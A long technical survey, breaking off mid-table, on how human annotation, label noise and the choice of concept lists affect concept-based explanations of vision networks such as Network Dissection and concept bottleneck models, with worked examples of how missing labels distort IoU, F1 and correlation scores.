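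People found some questions much easier than others. The probabilities they gave for eye colour nearly always added up to about 100%, as they should if exactly one option is right. The totals for the colour of the upperparts varied more, partly because a bird can have several colours there. People also had trouble with "size", which Collins and colleagues suggest is ambiguous. They gave substantial probability to some of the 200 attributes that Koh and colleagues had dropped, too.

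Collins and colleagues then checked whether the options people called 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. Most people did reasonably well, though many easy zeros for rare colours like purple inflated the result. People generally rated unlikely options too low and likely ones too high. They chose 0 and 100 most often, with another peak at 50, where the bars started.

Collins and colleagues averaged the original CUB answers for each species to decide which options were right. This penalises anyone who correctly describes a bird that is unusual for its species, so some of the apparent errors may be accurate observations. They also point out that even an expert may not know the right answer when a part is hidden. An ornithologist could say what colour the species' belly usually is, but that answer would come from knowledge of the species rather than from the photograph.

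### What random errors do to a concept bottleneck model

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong labels by treating CUB's species labels as correct, flipping each one with a fixed probability, and training CBMs on the result.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
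| none | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy seems to drop very little, but species accuracy drops sharply. One reason is that most labels start as "absent". If 20% start as "present", flipping 40% of all labels turns 32% of the table into false "present" labels and leaves 12% as true ones. About 73% of the "present" labels used for training are then wrong. On a second dataset, which covers animals, species accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 41.9%.

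About 23% of CUB's concepts lost more accuracy than average when labels were flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, the model got these concepts right only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all in this group. Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous, but their experiment cannot show this because every concept had the same chance of a flipped label, however clear or vague its meaning.

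Park and colleagues show that CBMs are fragile when labels contain random mistakes, but their figures can't be used to predict the effect of a given amount of human disagreement. When people disagree, related labels change together, often in the same way across similar images. If one worker writes "rufous" where another writes "red", two labels change, and the same thing will happen with the next reddish-brown bird. A hidden tail affects every tail attribute at once. The experiment also starts from the species labels, which already differ from the workers' answers in about 18% of cases.

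### Choosing a name

People may call the same thing by different names. ADE20K and LabelMe, two collections of photographs with outlined objects, deal with this in opposite ways. ADE20K relied on a single expert, who added a name to the list whenever a new kind of object appeared. LabelMe let many online workers type any name they liked. Pont-Tuset, Gygli and Ferrari (2019), in *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations*, observe that the ADE20K method keeps names consistent but does not scale to many annotators, while LabelMe's names are inconsistent. LabelMe's developers had to link names by hand to concepts in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, so that "taxi" and "automobile", for example, both counted as "car". They found a matching entry for 93% of the names.

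A single annotator can label images consistently only by making many small decisions and remembering them. *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012) contains the working notes of Adela Barriuso, who used the LabelMe tool to outline and name more than 250,000 objects in photographs of scenes. She had no training in computer vision.

When a cake was in a transparent container, Barriuso labeled only the container, because her rule was never to label anything behind glass or other transparent material. She called flowers in a pot "plant", cut flowers in a jar "flowers", and a window completely covered by a curtain "curtain". Her first language is Spanish, and two Spanish words both translated to "screen", which she was already using for computer screens, so she settled on "folding screen" and "shower screen". To keep such choices consistent, she filled several notebooks with word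 lists, first in the order she needed the words and later by topic.

These decisions are sensible, but they affect the score of any unit that follows a different rule. A cake detector that responds to the cake in the container, or a flower detector that responds to a potted geranium, would appear to be wrong. Barriuso called some of her own rules arbitrary and wondered whether others were right.

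She also left out objects she couldn't recognise or name, thinking it better to "pretend not to have seen them and skip to the next picture". She often skipped crowded or unfamiliar scenes, such as laboratories. A single annotator's omissions can therefore reflect the limits of what that person knows.

Pont-Tuset and colleagues tried to let people name objects freely, as LabelMe did, and to fix the resulting inconsistencies automatically. They asked 124 people to click on the objects in 15,100 photographs and type a name for each object. Each photograph was labelled by five people in India, and about a third were also labelled by five people in the United States. Together, the annotators produced 729,469 named points.

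A program then corrected the spelling, picked out the main noun and looked it up in a large database of concepts. Some words had several meanings, so the program grouped clicks that were close together and far from any others, assuming they marked the same object. If one person had written "bun" and another "food" at the same spot, "bun" meant the bread rather than the hairstyle. Grouping also helped with words missing from the database. People in India often wrote "spects" and people in the United States "specs", and the program matched both to "glasses".

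99.2% of the points ended up with a single meaning, and the names people used covered 4,020 different concepts. Pont-Tuset and colleagues checked 100 of the matches by hand and found 89 correct. One of the errors was "shades", which the program matched to shade instead of sunglasses.

They also counted how many concepts each photograph had if a given share of its annotators had to name a concept for it to count:

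| Share of annotators who must name the concept | Concepts per photograph |
|---|---|
| any one person | 19.7 |
| 25% | 9.0 |
| 50% | 5.4 |
| 75% | 3.0 |
| everyone | 1.4 |

A typical annotator named only 7.5 concepts per photograph, so much of the drop may come from people who didn't mention the sky or a wall but would have agreed that it was there. The drop therefore doesn't prove that people disagree about nearly everything. A comparison with experts, who had checked 100 of the photographs for a fixed list of 600 concepts, supports this explanation. On average, 95% of the concepts from that list that people named were correct, but even five people's combined answers included only 67% of those the experts had found. When people name things freely, their answers are good evidence that a concept is present but poor evidence that one is absent.

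Another solution is to teach everyone the same names. Gygli and Ferrari (2019), in *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing*, had people click on objects and say what they were. In early trials, these annotators missed more objects than people who could see a list of names on the screen. The researchers then had annotators memorise the list and practise on 80 images. The annotators saw their mistakes after each image and had to repeat the training if they missed the accuracy targets. Afterwards they rarely used a name that was not on the list, and they found about as many objects as COCO's annotators had.

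This kind of training gets annotators to agree on words, which a dataset needs, but it can also force a wrong answer. Pont-Tuset and colleagues give the example of an alpaca. If the list has "sheep" but not "alpaca", annotators may well choose "sheep", and several may agree.

### Choosing how specific to be

A person who points at the side of a parked minivan could correctly say "vehicle", "minivan" or "window". Whether "vehicle" and "minivan" conflict depends on how the dataset stores them. A minivan is a kind of vehicle, so a label table can mark both as present whenever someone writes "minivan". But if someone writes only "vehicle", the "minivan" cell should stay unknown.

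A minivan's window is part of the minivan, so its pixels belong to the masks of both concepts. Some datasets allow only one label per pixel. If that label is "minivan", the evaluation will count a unit's correct response to the window as an error.

How specifically people name an object depends on what they know about it. Pont-Tuset and colleagues asked annotators to be as specific as they could, writing "labrador" if they knew the breed and "animal" if they didn't recognise the animal. Some wrote "English marigold" where others wrote "flower". Both are correct, but a table that treats them as unrelated names will show a disagreement.

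Pont-Tuset and colleagues tried to fill in the missing detail automatically. For a point that someone had labelled "dog", their program found the most similar-looking point that another annotator had labelled with a breed, and copied the breed. When they hid specific names that they already had, the program recovered 83.6% of them, compared with 58.5% for always guessing the most common option. It was right 95% of the time for the half of the points where it was most confident. This is useful for enlarging a dataset, but about one in six of the added names would be wrong, and they come from a model's measure of visual similarity rather than a person's judgement of the image.

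Pont-Tuset and colleagues also measured the trade-off between general and specific names. A list's coverage is the share of labelled points that fall under any of its names, and its specificity is the share of those covered points whose exact label is on the list. A list containing only "animal" would cover every dog and cat but have low specificity, because few people write "animal" when they see a dog. They found that 80 names chosen from their annotators' answers did better on both measures than the 600 names of Open Images, the dataset their photographs came from. However, they chose and tested the 80 names on the same answers, which gives those names an advantage.

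### Which disagreements more raters can settle

Asking more people helps when the disagreement comes from mistakes. Suppose each rater has a 13% chance of being wrong, about the error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues estimated for their raters, and that the mistakes are independent. If $e$ is the chance of a mistake, the majority of three raters is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

which is 4.6% for $e = 0.13$. With five raters it falls to 1.8%. If the raters all make the same mistake, for example because the instructions mislead them or the list lacks "alpaca", the vote does not help.

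Suppose that 60% of people would call a certain dog large and 40% would not, and that nobody has made a mistake. A vote among three people says "large" about 65% of the time, so repeating the vote with other people could easily change the label. A vote among 101 people says "large" about 98% of the time. The label is now stable, but 40% of people still disagree with it, and the table no longer records their disagreement.

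To tell mistakes from legitimate differences, researchers need several answers per image and a record of who gave each one. Pont-Tuset and colleagues had both, so they could see that certain annotators regularly knew the names of flowers. CUB has neither for its attributes, but it includes a file with the percentage of answers that marked each attribute as present for each species, which preserves more information than the majority vote. If that percentage is 70% for black underparts, the other 30% of answers could reflect birds with white underparts, birds with hidden underparts or mistakes by workers.

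In medicine, experts who label images often resolve their differences. Two radiologists graded the overall severity of arthritis in each knee x-ray that Koh and colleagues used. If they disagreed on certain important points, a third radiologist graded the x-ray, and if that grade matched neither of the others, all three met to agree on one. The more senior reader settled smaller disagreements. This procedure covered the severity grade and joint narrowing. The other eight of the ten concepts in the CBM, including bone spurs, had only one reader, so there is no record of how often a second would have disagreed.

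A single trained annotator can work well for naming concepts. It matters little whether a dataset uses "sofa" or "couch", as long as it always uses the same word, and Barriuso's notebooks kept names consistent across thousands of photographs without any later merging of synonyms. If the rules are written down, a researcher can also work out why a cake detector scored badly. However, with only one annotator, nobody finds out which labels another person would have disputed. Having a second person label a small sample would reveal this with little extra work.

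For vague attributes like "large" or "shiny", it is better to keep the spread of answers. A concept vector with entries like 0.6 can be correlated directly with a unit's activations. When people interpret a phrase differently, a researcher can also keep each person's answer separate, as SAM 3's developers did when they scored their model against three annotators. Both options take more work than collecting a single answer, and Collins and colleagues add that people take considerably longer when they have to state their uncertainty.

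If a table records the fraction of raters who applied a label, an entry of 0.5 could mean that half were sure a dog was large and half were sure it wasn't, or that every rater was guessing about a belly hidden behind a branch. The dog is a real borderline case, and a unit that responds to it moderately may be tracking the concept well. The photograph of the hidden belly provides no evidence about a belly detector, so the table needs a separate "not visible" mark that lets researchers exclude it.

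## How methods choose their concept list, and how the choice changes the explanation

Someone has to choose the concepts that form the columns of a label table before anyone can fill it in. The choice matters because most methods can only give a unit a name that is on their list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that may be named "pool table" when the only options are ImageNet's class names. A language model suggested other names, including "weightlifting", which activates the neuron more strongly.

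### Why no list is complete

The 1,197 concepts labeled in Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, can be combined into about 716,000 pairs and 285 million triples. Nearly all of these combinations are useless, but a few, like "striped belly" or "dog on a bed", might be what a unit responds to, and nobody can tell in advance which. Some properties are also easy to forget because they are neither objects nor parts. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) named one unit "asleep", and the images that activate it show sleeping animals of several species.

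A unit can respond to something that is missing. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises an Irish setter partly because the photograph doesn't contain the snout of another breed. A list of things that appear in photographs has no entry for this kind of absence. Other patterns may have no common name because people have never needed one or never noticed the pattern.

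### Where the lists come from

Bau and colleagues built Broden from image collections that people had already labelled. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the four collections as ADE20K, Pascal, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. Together they cover objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. The best argument for Broden is that it has pixel masks as well as image-level labels. Using the same concept list for every network also makes the networks comparable.

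The main objection to the list is that it reflects which labels already existed. A unit that responds to something not on the list still gets the name of the listed concept it overlaps most, as long as the overlap passes the lenient threshold of 0.04. Other hand-labelled lists are even shorter. For example, PartImageNet, a dataset of object parts, has 40 concepts.

The class names of a dataset are even easier to obtain, since every image already has a class label. Zaigrajew and colleagues start from ImageNet's 1,000 class names because they are varied and resemble what many vision models learned from. But class names mostly refer to whole objects, so if a unit responds to stripes, the best available name may be "zebra" or "tiger". Calling the unit "zebra" also explains little about how the network recognises a zebra, which is why some methods remove class names from their lists.

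Label-Free CBM, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) from 2023, gets its concept list from a language model. According to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), researchers using this kind of method give the language model the name of each class and ask for descriptive attributes. A vision-language model such as CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each image, so nobody has to label anything. Researchers can therefore build a CBM for almost any classification task, and an expert can still edit the list.

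A language model tends to list facts about a class whether or not a photograph can show them. The lists in *Language in a Bottle* (2022) include "heaviest living species of bovid" for the water buffalo and "great tool for pounding object" for the hammer. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives "spicy" and "loud" as further examples and argues that such concepts make explanations less transparent. Tapli and colleagues disagree, saying that contextual and abstract concepts are often critical for understanding an image.

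A photograph can only provide evidence of "loud" through something visible, like a drum kit, and an explanation that uses the label "loud" leaves this out. A more detailed concept list doesn't necessarily help. *Language in a Bottle* reports that CLIP had more trouble matching concepts to images when the list was more varied and specific.

SpLiCE (2024) uses words that often appear in image captions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) builds on SpLiCE's list of about 13,000 words from COCO captions. These captions describe pictures, so many of the words refer to visible things, and the same list can serve many tasks. *Discover-then-Name* instead takes its names from the 20,000 most frequent English words, a broader but less visual list. Both methods choose words by how often people use them, which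 may have little to do with what a particular network computes. Single words also can't express concepts such as "striped belly".

### Doing without a list

Some methods write free descriptions. MILAN trains a captioning network on human annotations and uses it to describe units. MAIA gives a language model that can see images a set of tools for selecting, generating and editing them, so that it can run its own experiments on a unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues criticise MILAN's descriptions for often missing broad concepts and MAIA for its complexity. Their own method, LINE, works in a loop:

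1. It ranks the 1,000 ImageNet class names by how strongly 50 photographs of each class activate the neuron, and keeps the best five and five random others.
2. A small language model reads these names and their scores and proposes a new name.
3. An image generator draws five pictures of the proposed concept.
4. The neuron's average activation on the five pictures becomes the new name's score.

After ten rounds, the language model also generates a broader phrase that summarises the top three names. The neuron gets the name with the highest score. In tests on several networks, an average of 25% of the neurons got names that were not among the ImageNet classes, with 44% for one network.

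This is good evidence that class names miss concepts that activate neurons strongly, but weaker evidence that the new names are better descriptions. LINE's score is computed only from pictures of the proposed concept, so, like precision, it favours narrow names. For the neuron above, "weightlifting" scored higher than the broader "table-based exercise".

Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also used whole datasets to correlate the neurons' activations with a vision-language model's scores for the names. LINE came first overall among four methods, but its average correlation was only about 0.05.

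LINE still depends on its starting list. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that its search failed for a feature that responds to graduation clothes, because the ImageNet names it started from were unrelated to the feature. LINE also needs an image generator that can draw the concept. The generator struggled with "weighted axis", and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar trouble with medical and satellite images.

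Another approach is to discover the units first and name them afterwards. De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations and discard latents that are almost never active. They use GPT-4.1 to name each remaining latent from ten images that activate it strongly, with the most important regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. After merging names with nearly the same meaning, they use GPT-4.1 to label about 1,000 images for each concept, then train a CBM on these labels.

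The argument for this order is that the list consists of things the network has already learned. A list written in advance may contain concepts that the network cannot learn from the data or that don't help with the task. Discovery can also reveal concepts missing from the existing annotations, such as the ship masts that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found.

But discovery still requires choices. De Santis and colleagues limit the number of latents to four times the number of activations because labelling more would cost too much, so the budget partly determines the list. The names still come from GPT-4.1's vocabulary. De Santis and colleagues regard each name as a hypothesis about the latent, so they train a new layer on the labels instead of using the latents directly. This makes the names in the final CBM more trustworthy, but the CBM's concepts may no longer match the latents they came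 from.

When a model draws the masks, the wording of the concept list can change the labels too. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a segmentation model to outline the concepts on the list. For the bird photographs in CUB, adding "bird's" to the names of body parts improved the masks. The list was refined over several rounds, and the paper says that better lists may exist. A researcher who compares two lists with such a method is therefore also comparing two sets of labels.

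### One network, two sets of images

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the probing dataset. They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets belong to Broden and have labels for objects and parts.

Network Dissection found names for 123 neurons with both collections. Here are six of them, with the IoU for each name:

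| Neuron | Name with ADE20K | IoU | Name with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | bookcase | 0.070 | bus | 0.048 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the last two rows as agreement. They report in their main text that 60 of the 123 neurons got very different names, but their appendix gives 69. A neuron could respond to both of its concepts, but they found that only 7 of the 69 passed the 0.04 threshold for both.

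Many of these scores are very low. Neither "bookcase" nor "bus" describes neuron 22 well, so it isn't surprising that a small change swaps one poor name for another.

Neuron 257 is harder to dismiss because it matches "bus" fairly well on Pascal, yet its best match on ADE20K is "tent". ADE20K also has a label for buses, "autobus", so the difference must come from the images or how annotators labelled them, rather than from a missing label.

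The other two methods Ramaswamy and colleagues tried were also unstable. In one, they predicted the network's output from the concept labels and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. For "hockey arena", these were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "cornfield", they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20K, but tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

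They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 fairly common concepts on each collection. The vectors were good at separating images with the concept from images without it, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.078 according to the main text and 0.087 according to a table. Two random directions in the layer's 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Many directions can separate the same images, so the two vectors don't necessarily capture different concepts. But TCAV measures the model's sensitivity along one particular direction, so its scores could still depend on which vector is used.

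Pascal and ADE20K differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. To measure how well each collection represents the network's behaviour, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer to copy its original predictions. The copy agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images, even though it could use all the network's features. An explanation limited to named concepts would presumably do worse.

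Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training images. They admit this is hard, since few large datasets have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation like "this is a bathroom because it contains a toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that toilets should then be easier to learn than bathrooms. To check this, they trained linear classifiers to predict concepts from the features of a network trained on ImageNet. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above images without it. Average precision tends to be lower for rare concepts, so they adjusted the scores as if all concepts and classes were equally common.

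| Dataset | Median score for concepts | Median score for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB concepts, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

They then looked at the five most important concepts in the explanations of ten random scene classes. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

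Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easy to learn. Their results cast doubt on explanations that rely on hard concepts such as screen doors, but don't rule out that the network uses such concepts. A network can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer, just as a majority vote of three raters can be more accurate than each rater alone. The comparison between concepts and classes also favours the classes, because their scores come from networks trained to recognise them, while the concept classifiers used features learned for another purpose. Some Broden concepts also had little more than ten positive examples.

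### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran an experiment with 125 people from Mechanical Turk. Most participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and selected the concepts they could see. The interface used their selections to calculate a score for each of four scene classes, and the participants guessed which class the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct selections would give the network's class the highest score.

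| Explanation | People | Median time per image | Share of present concepts found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| example images | 25 | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, accuracy is how often the highest-scoring class, based on people's selections, was the one the network had predicted. Guessing would give 25%. The advantage of concepts over examples is too small to mean much, because accuracy varied widely within each group (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points).

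Participants then saw how often explanations of each length agreed with the network, and chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64, the longest option.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts in an explanation, which can be far fewer than the number on the method's concept list. People clearly became slower and missed more concepts as the number of concepts grew, but accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32, and nobody tried the task with more than 32. The limit therefore rests mostly on people's preferences. A Koh-style CBM can use all 112 of its concepts in one prediction, which is too many for people to check. Network Dissection chooses from 1,197 concepts but gives each unit only one name, so a longer list doesn't make its explanations harder to read.

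### A test of whether a list is large enough

Canizales and colleagues say that how many concepts an ideal list should contain, and which ones, is still an open problem. They propose a test based on erasing concepts. CLIP turns both words and images into vectors, so each word on the list has its own direction and nobody needs to label images for it. For a network other than CLIP, they first translate its activations into CLIP's space with a linear map. They erase every listed concept from an image's vector, translate the result back and let the network classify it again. The test result is

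$$\alpha = \frac{\text{images whose prediction changes when every listed concept is erased}}{\text{all images}}$$

If a prediction stays the same, the network still has enough information to make it, so the concept list must be incomplete. A higher $\alpha$ is therefore better.

Canizales and colleagues reduced the 13,000 caption words to 1,500 by removing function words, near-duplicates and words too similar to the classes. They ranked the rest by how strongly the dataset's images activate them, whether positively or negatively, and tested lists of different lengths. They also compared three ways of erasing:

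- **Ortho**, their own method, makes the smallest change to the vector that brings the score of every erased word to zero.
- **SpLiCE** rewrites the vector as a sum of a few word directions and drops the erased words from the sum.
- **LEACE** uses example images to change the vector so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

They ran the test on CLIP itself, using 20,000 images in ten classes. With 50 words, $\alpha$ was 0.875 for LEACE but below 0.5 for the other two methods. With 150 words, it was at least 0.75 for all three. When they ranked the words by caption frequency instead, they needed 650 words to reach 0.75. Their final lists had 150 to 300 words, because searching for explanations takes much longer with longer lists.

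A low $\alpha$ is a useful warning, but a high one doesn't show that the list contains the right concepts. CLIP's vectors have 512 dimensions, so erasing 512 words with independent directions using Ortho leaves a vector of zeros, whatever the words mean. The network would then give the same answer for every image, and with ten equally common classes about 90% of its predictions would change. Even erasing 150 random directions would remove 29% of a vector's squared length on average. The test doesn't include a comparison with an equally long list of random words, which would show how much of the result comes from removing dimensions.

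The comparison with frequent words shows that the choice of words matters as well as their number. It doesn't show that the words' meanings matter, because ranking words by activation selects the directions along which the vectors are longest, and erasing those directions removes more of the vectors.

For SpLiCE, erasing every word leaves nothing of the sum, whichever words were on the list. The results differ between lists because Canizales and colleagues don't count an image as a success if rewriting its vector already changes the prediction. In effect, $\alpha$ measures whether the listed words can rebuild the vector well enough to preserve the prediction. This is arguably a better test of a list, but because it differs from what $\alpha$ measures for the other two methods, the three methods' numbers are hard to compare.

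Canizales and colleagues found some strange explanations with these lists. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for satellite images of annual crops, and one explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". They take such results as signs that the network relies on irrelevant concepts. The direction for "sausage" may instead overlap with one that the network uses for something else. Erasing "sausage" would change the prediction in either case.

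### Classifying images with random words

Another common argument for a concept list is that a CBM using it classifies images accurately. Tapli and colleagues tested this argument with lists that should be useless. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and, separately, with terms from Roman law. On ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the CBMs were still more than 85% accurate. De Santis and colleagues cite an earlier study from 2023 in which random words gave about the same accuracy as real concepts.

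Tapli and colleagues trace their result to the design of many recent CBMs, including Label-Free CBM. These models calculate the concept scores by multiplying the image features $f(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$, and the class scores by multiplying the concept scores by another matrix $W_f$:

$$\text{class scores} = W_f\,(W_c\,f(x)) = (W_f W_c)\,f(x) = W f(x)$$

The two steps are equivalent to a single matrix $W$, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier. If the list has at least as many independent concepts as there are features, a suitable $W_f$ can undo $W_c$ and produce any $W$, whatever the concepts are called. With a shorter list, the concepts restrict which classifiers are possible.

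Accuracy alone therefore can't validate a concept list. A fairer test compares the list with an equally long list of random strings. If real concepts gave 87% accuracy and random strings 85%, the meaning of the concepts would account for at most two percentage points. The problem is less direct for CBMs like Koh and colleagues', because they learn from concept labels and nobody can label photographs for a random string such as "hboxpfschan". But those models can also pass on information unrelated to the concept, for example by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes.

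Low accuracy also does not prove that a list is bad. Saralajew and colleagues trained species classifiers on answers from workers who were looking at the birds, and the classifiers still had low accuracy.

*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes a related experiment with a classifier trained on CLIP's concept scores. The classifier did better with those scores than with the true concept labels, which suggests that it used information in the scores unrelated to the named concepts. Part of the difference may be because the classifier was trained on scores rather than labels.

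Tapli and colleagues propose to fix the problem by adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. They say accuracy then reflects how relevant the concepts are. However, they train this step to reproduce a vision-language model's similarity scores, which are a linear function of that model's image vector. The scores for a long enough list of random strings could in principle preserve all the information in that vector, so the comparison with random words is still necessary.

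De Santis and colleagues limit how many concepts contribute to each decision. The limit makes it harder for a model to combine hundreds of meaningless scores into a good prediction, and keeps explanations short enough to read.

Tapli and colleagues also suggest a way to judge a list before training. They convert an image's $K$ concept scores into shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to 1 and calculate their entropy:

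$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all of them respond about equally. Tapli and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of a good list because they assume that a good explanation needs only a few concepts. But the highest possible entropy for a list of $K$ concepts is $\log K$, which is 2.3 for 10 concepts and 6.9 for 1,000, so short lists have an advantage. Low entropy also doesn't show that the concepts that stand out are in the image.

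### Does a concept need a name?

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe concepts as units that people can interpret, and nearly all the methods above output a word or phrase. Words are useful because someone who reads that a unit detects wheels can predict how it will respond to a new photograph without having seen any of its activations. Other people can also check the claim by labeling images for "wheel".

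The main argument against requiring a concept to have a name is that it limits explanations to what people already know. De Santis and colleagues point out that machine learning systems often match or exceed human experts, so people might learn something from them. They cite a 2025 study in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. If people can learn a new concept from a program, requiring them to already have a word for it seems too strict. Still, grandmasters are unusually good at learning chess, and the result doesn't show that people could learn every pattern a vision model uses.

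Hesse and colleagues define a concept without mentioning names or people at all. For them, a concept is a family of input patterns that have the same effect on a neuron. The effect can be negative. If $C$ is 1 when the concept is in image $x$ and 0 when it isn't, a neuron $f$ encodes the concept's absence when

$$f(x, C=1) < f(x, C=0)$$

Adding a snout of the wrong breed might lower the activation of an "Irish setter" neuron. The images that activate such a neuron most strongly don't show that kind of snout, so someone who names neurons from their top images will miss it. Hesse and colleagues therefore also look for the images that lower the activation most. Some earlier methods can produce explanations like "not snout", but this only means that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with snouts. It doesn't show that a snout suppresses the neuron.

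This definition covers patterns that no list contains, but it makes the claim "this neuron detects a concept" hard to test. If the neuron's response determines which images belong to the concept, the neuron will always match the concept, so a test needs some other way to decide which images belong.

Researchers could use examples instead of a name to convey the pattern a unit responds to. They could show people images that do and don't activate the unit, ask them to sort new images into the same two groups, and compare the results with the unit's activations. If people sort the new images correctly, they have learned to recognise the pattern, even if they would each name it differently. If they can't, the pattern may still be important to the network, but it isn't a concept in the sense of something a person can recognise in an image.

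## What incomplete labels and incomplete lists do to evaluation scores

Suppose a unit is active on every image that shows an apple and on no other image. Annotators found the apples in only some of these images, and the label table has a 0 for the rest. "Apple" is exactly the right explanation, but its score depends on how many apples the annotators found.

### A perfect unit with missing labels

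Let $N$ be the number of images with an apple and $r$ the fraction of them that annotators labelled. The unit is active on all $N$ images, so $n_a = N$. The table records an apple in $rN$ images, and the unit is active on every one of them, so $n_c$ and $n_{ac}$ are both $rN$. The formulas for IoU and F1 then give

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{rN}{N + rN - rN} = r \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2rN}{N + rN} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

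Correlation also depends on how common apples are. If a share $\gamma$ of all images shows one, the correlation is

$$\frac{r\gamma - \gamma \cdot r\gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\; r\gamma(1-r\gamma)}} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-\gamma)}{1-r\gamma}}$$

For a rare concept, $\gamma$ is close to 0 and the correlation is close to $\sqrt{r}$. If half of the apples are labelled ($r = 0.5$), the correlation is 0.71 for a rare concept and 0.58 for one that appears in half of all images.

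The table compares the perfect unit with a unit that is active only on the labelled half of the apples.

| Score with half of the labels missing | Unit active on all apples | Unit active only on labelled apples |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Correlation (rare concept) | 0.71 | 1 |

Incomplete labels make the perfect unit look mediocre and a unit that misses half of the apples look perfect. With complete labels, the two columns would swap. Units like the second may well exist, because annotators tend to overlook small and partly hidden objects, and a unit that responds only to large apples in full view would miss many of the same ones.

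Missing labels can also lead to a unit getting the wrong name. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 200 images that show a wheel, but annotators labelled the wheels in only 80 of them. They labelled the cars in all 150 images that show one, and 120 of those images also show a wheel. The unit's IoU is 80/200, or 0.40, with "wheel" and 120/230, or 0.52, with "car". A method that picks the name with the highest IoU will therefore name the unit "car", even though it detects wheels.

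Even when labels are missing at random, they can lower some units' scores more than others'. Suppose 100 images contain a concept. A broad unit is active on all of them and on 50 other images, for an IoU of 0.67. A narrow unit is active on 65 of them and nothing else, for an IoU of 0.65. If half of the labels go missing at random, the broad unit's IoU falls to 0.33 and the narrow unit's to about 0.39, so the narrow unit now scores higher.

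### How many labels are missing in practice

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled four well-known datasets to find out how complete they are: Cityscapes and KITTI, which contain street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday photographs. Workers marked everything that might belong to a class, other workers drew boxes around the marked objects, and at least 11 people judged what each object was. Experts then searched a sample of 500 or 600 images per dataset for objects missing from the original labels. The last three columns of the table apply the formulas above to a perfect unit for a rare concept.

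| Dataset | Objects missing from the original labels | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
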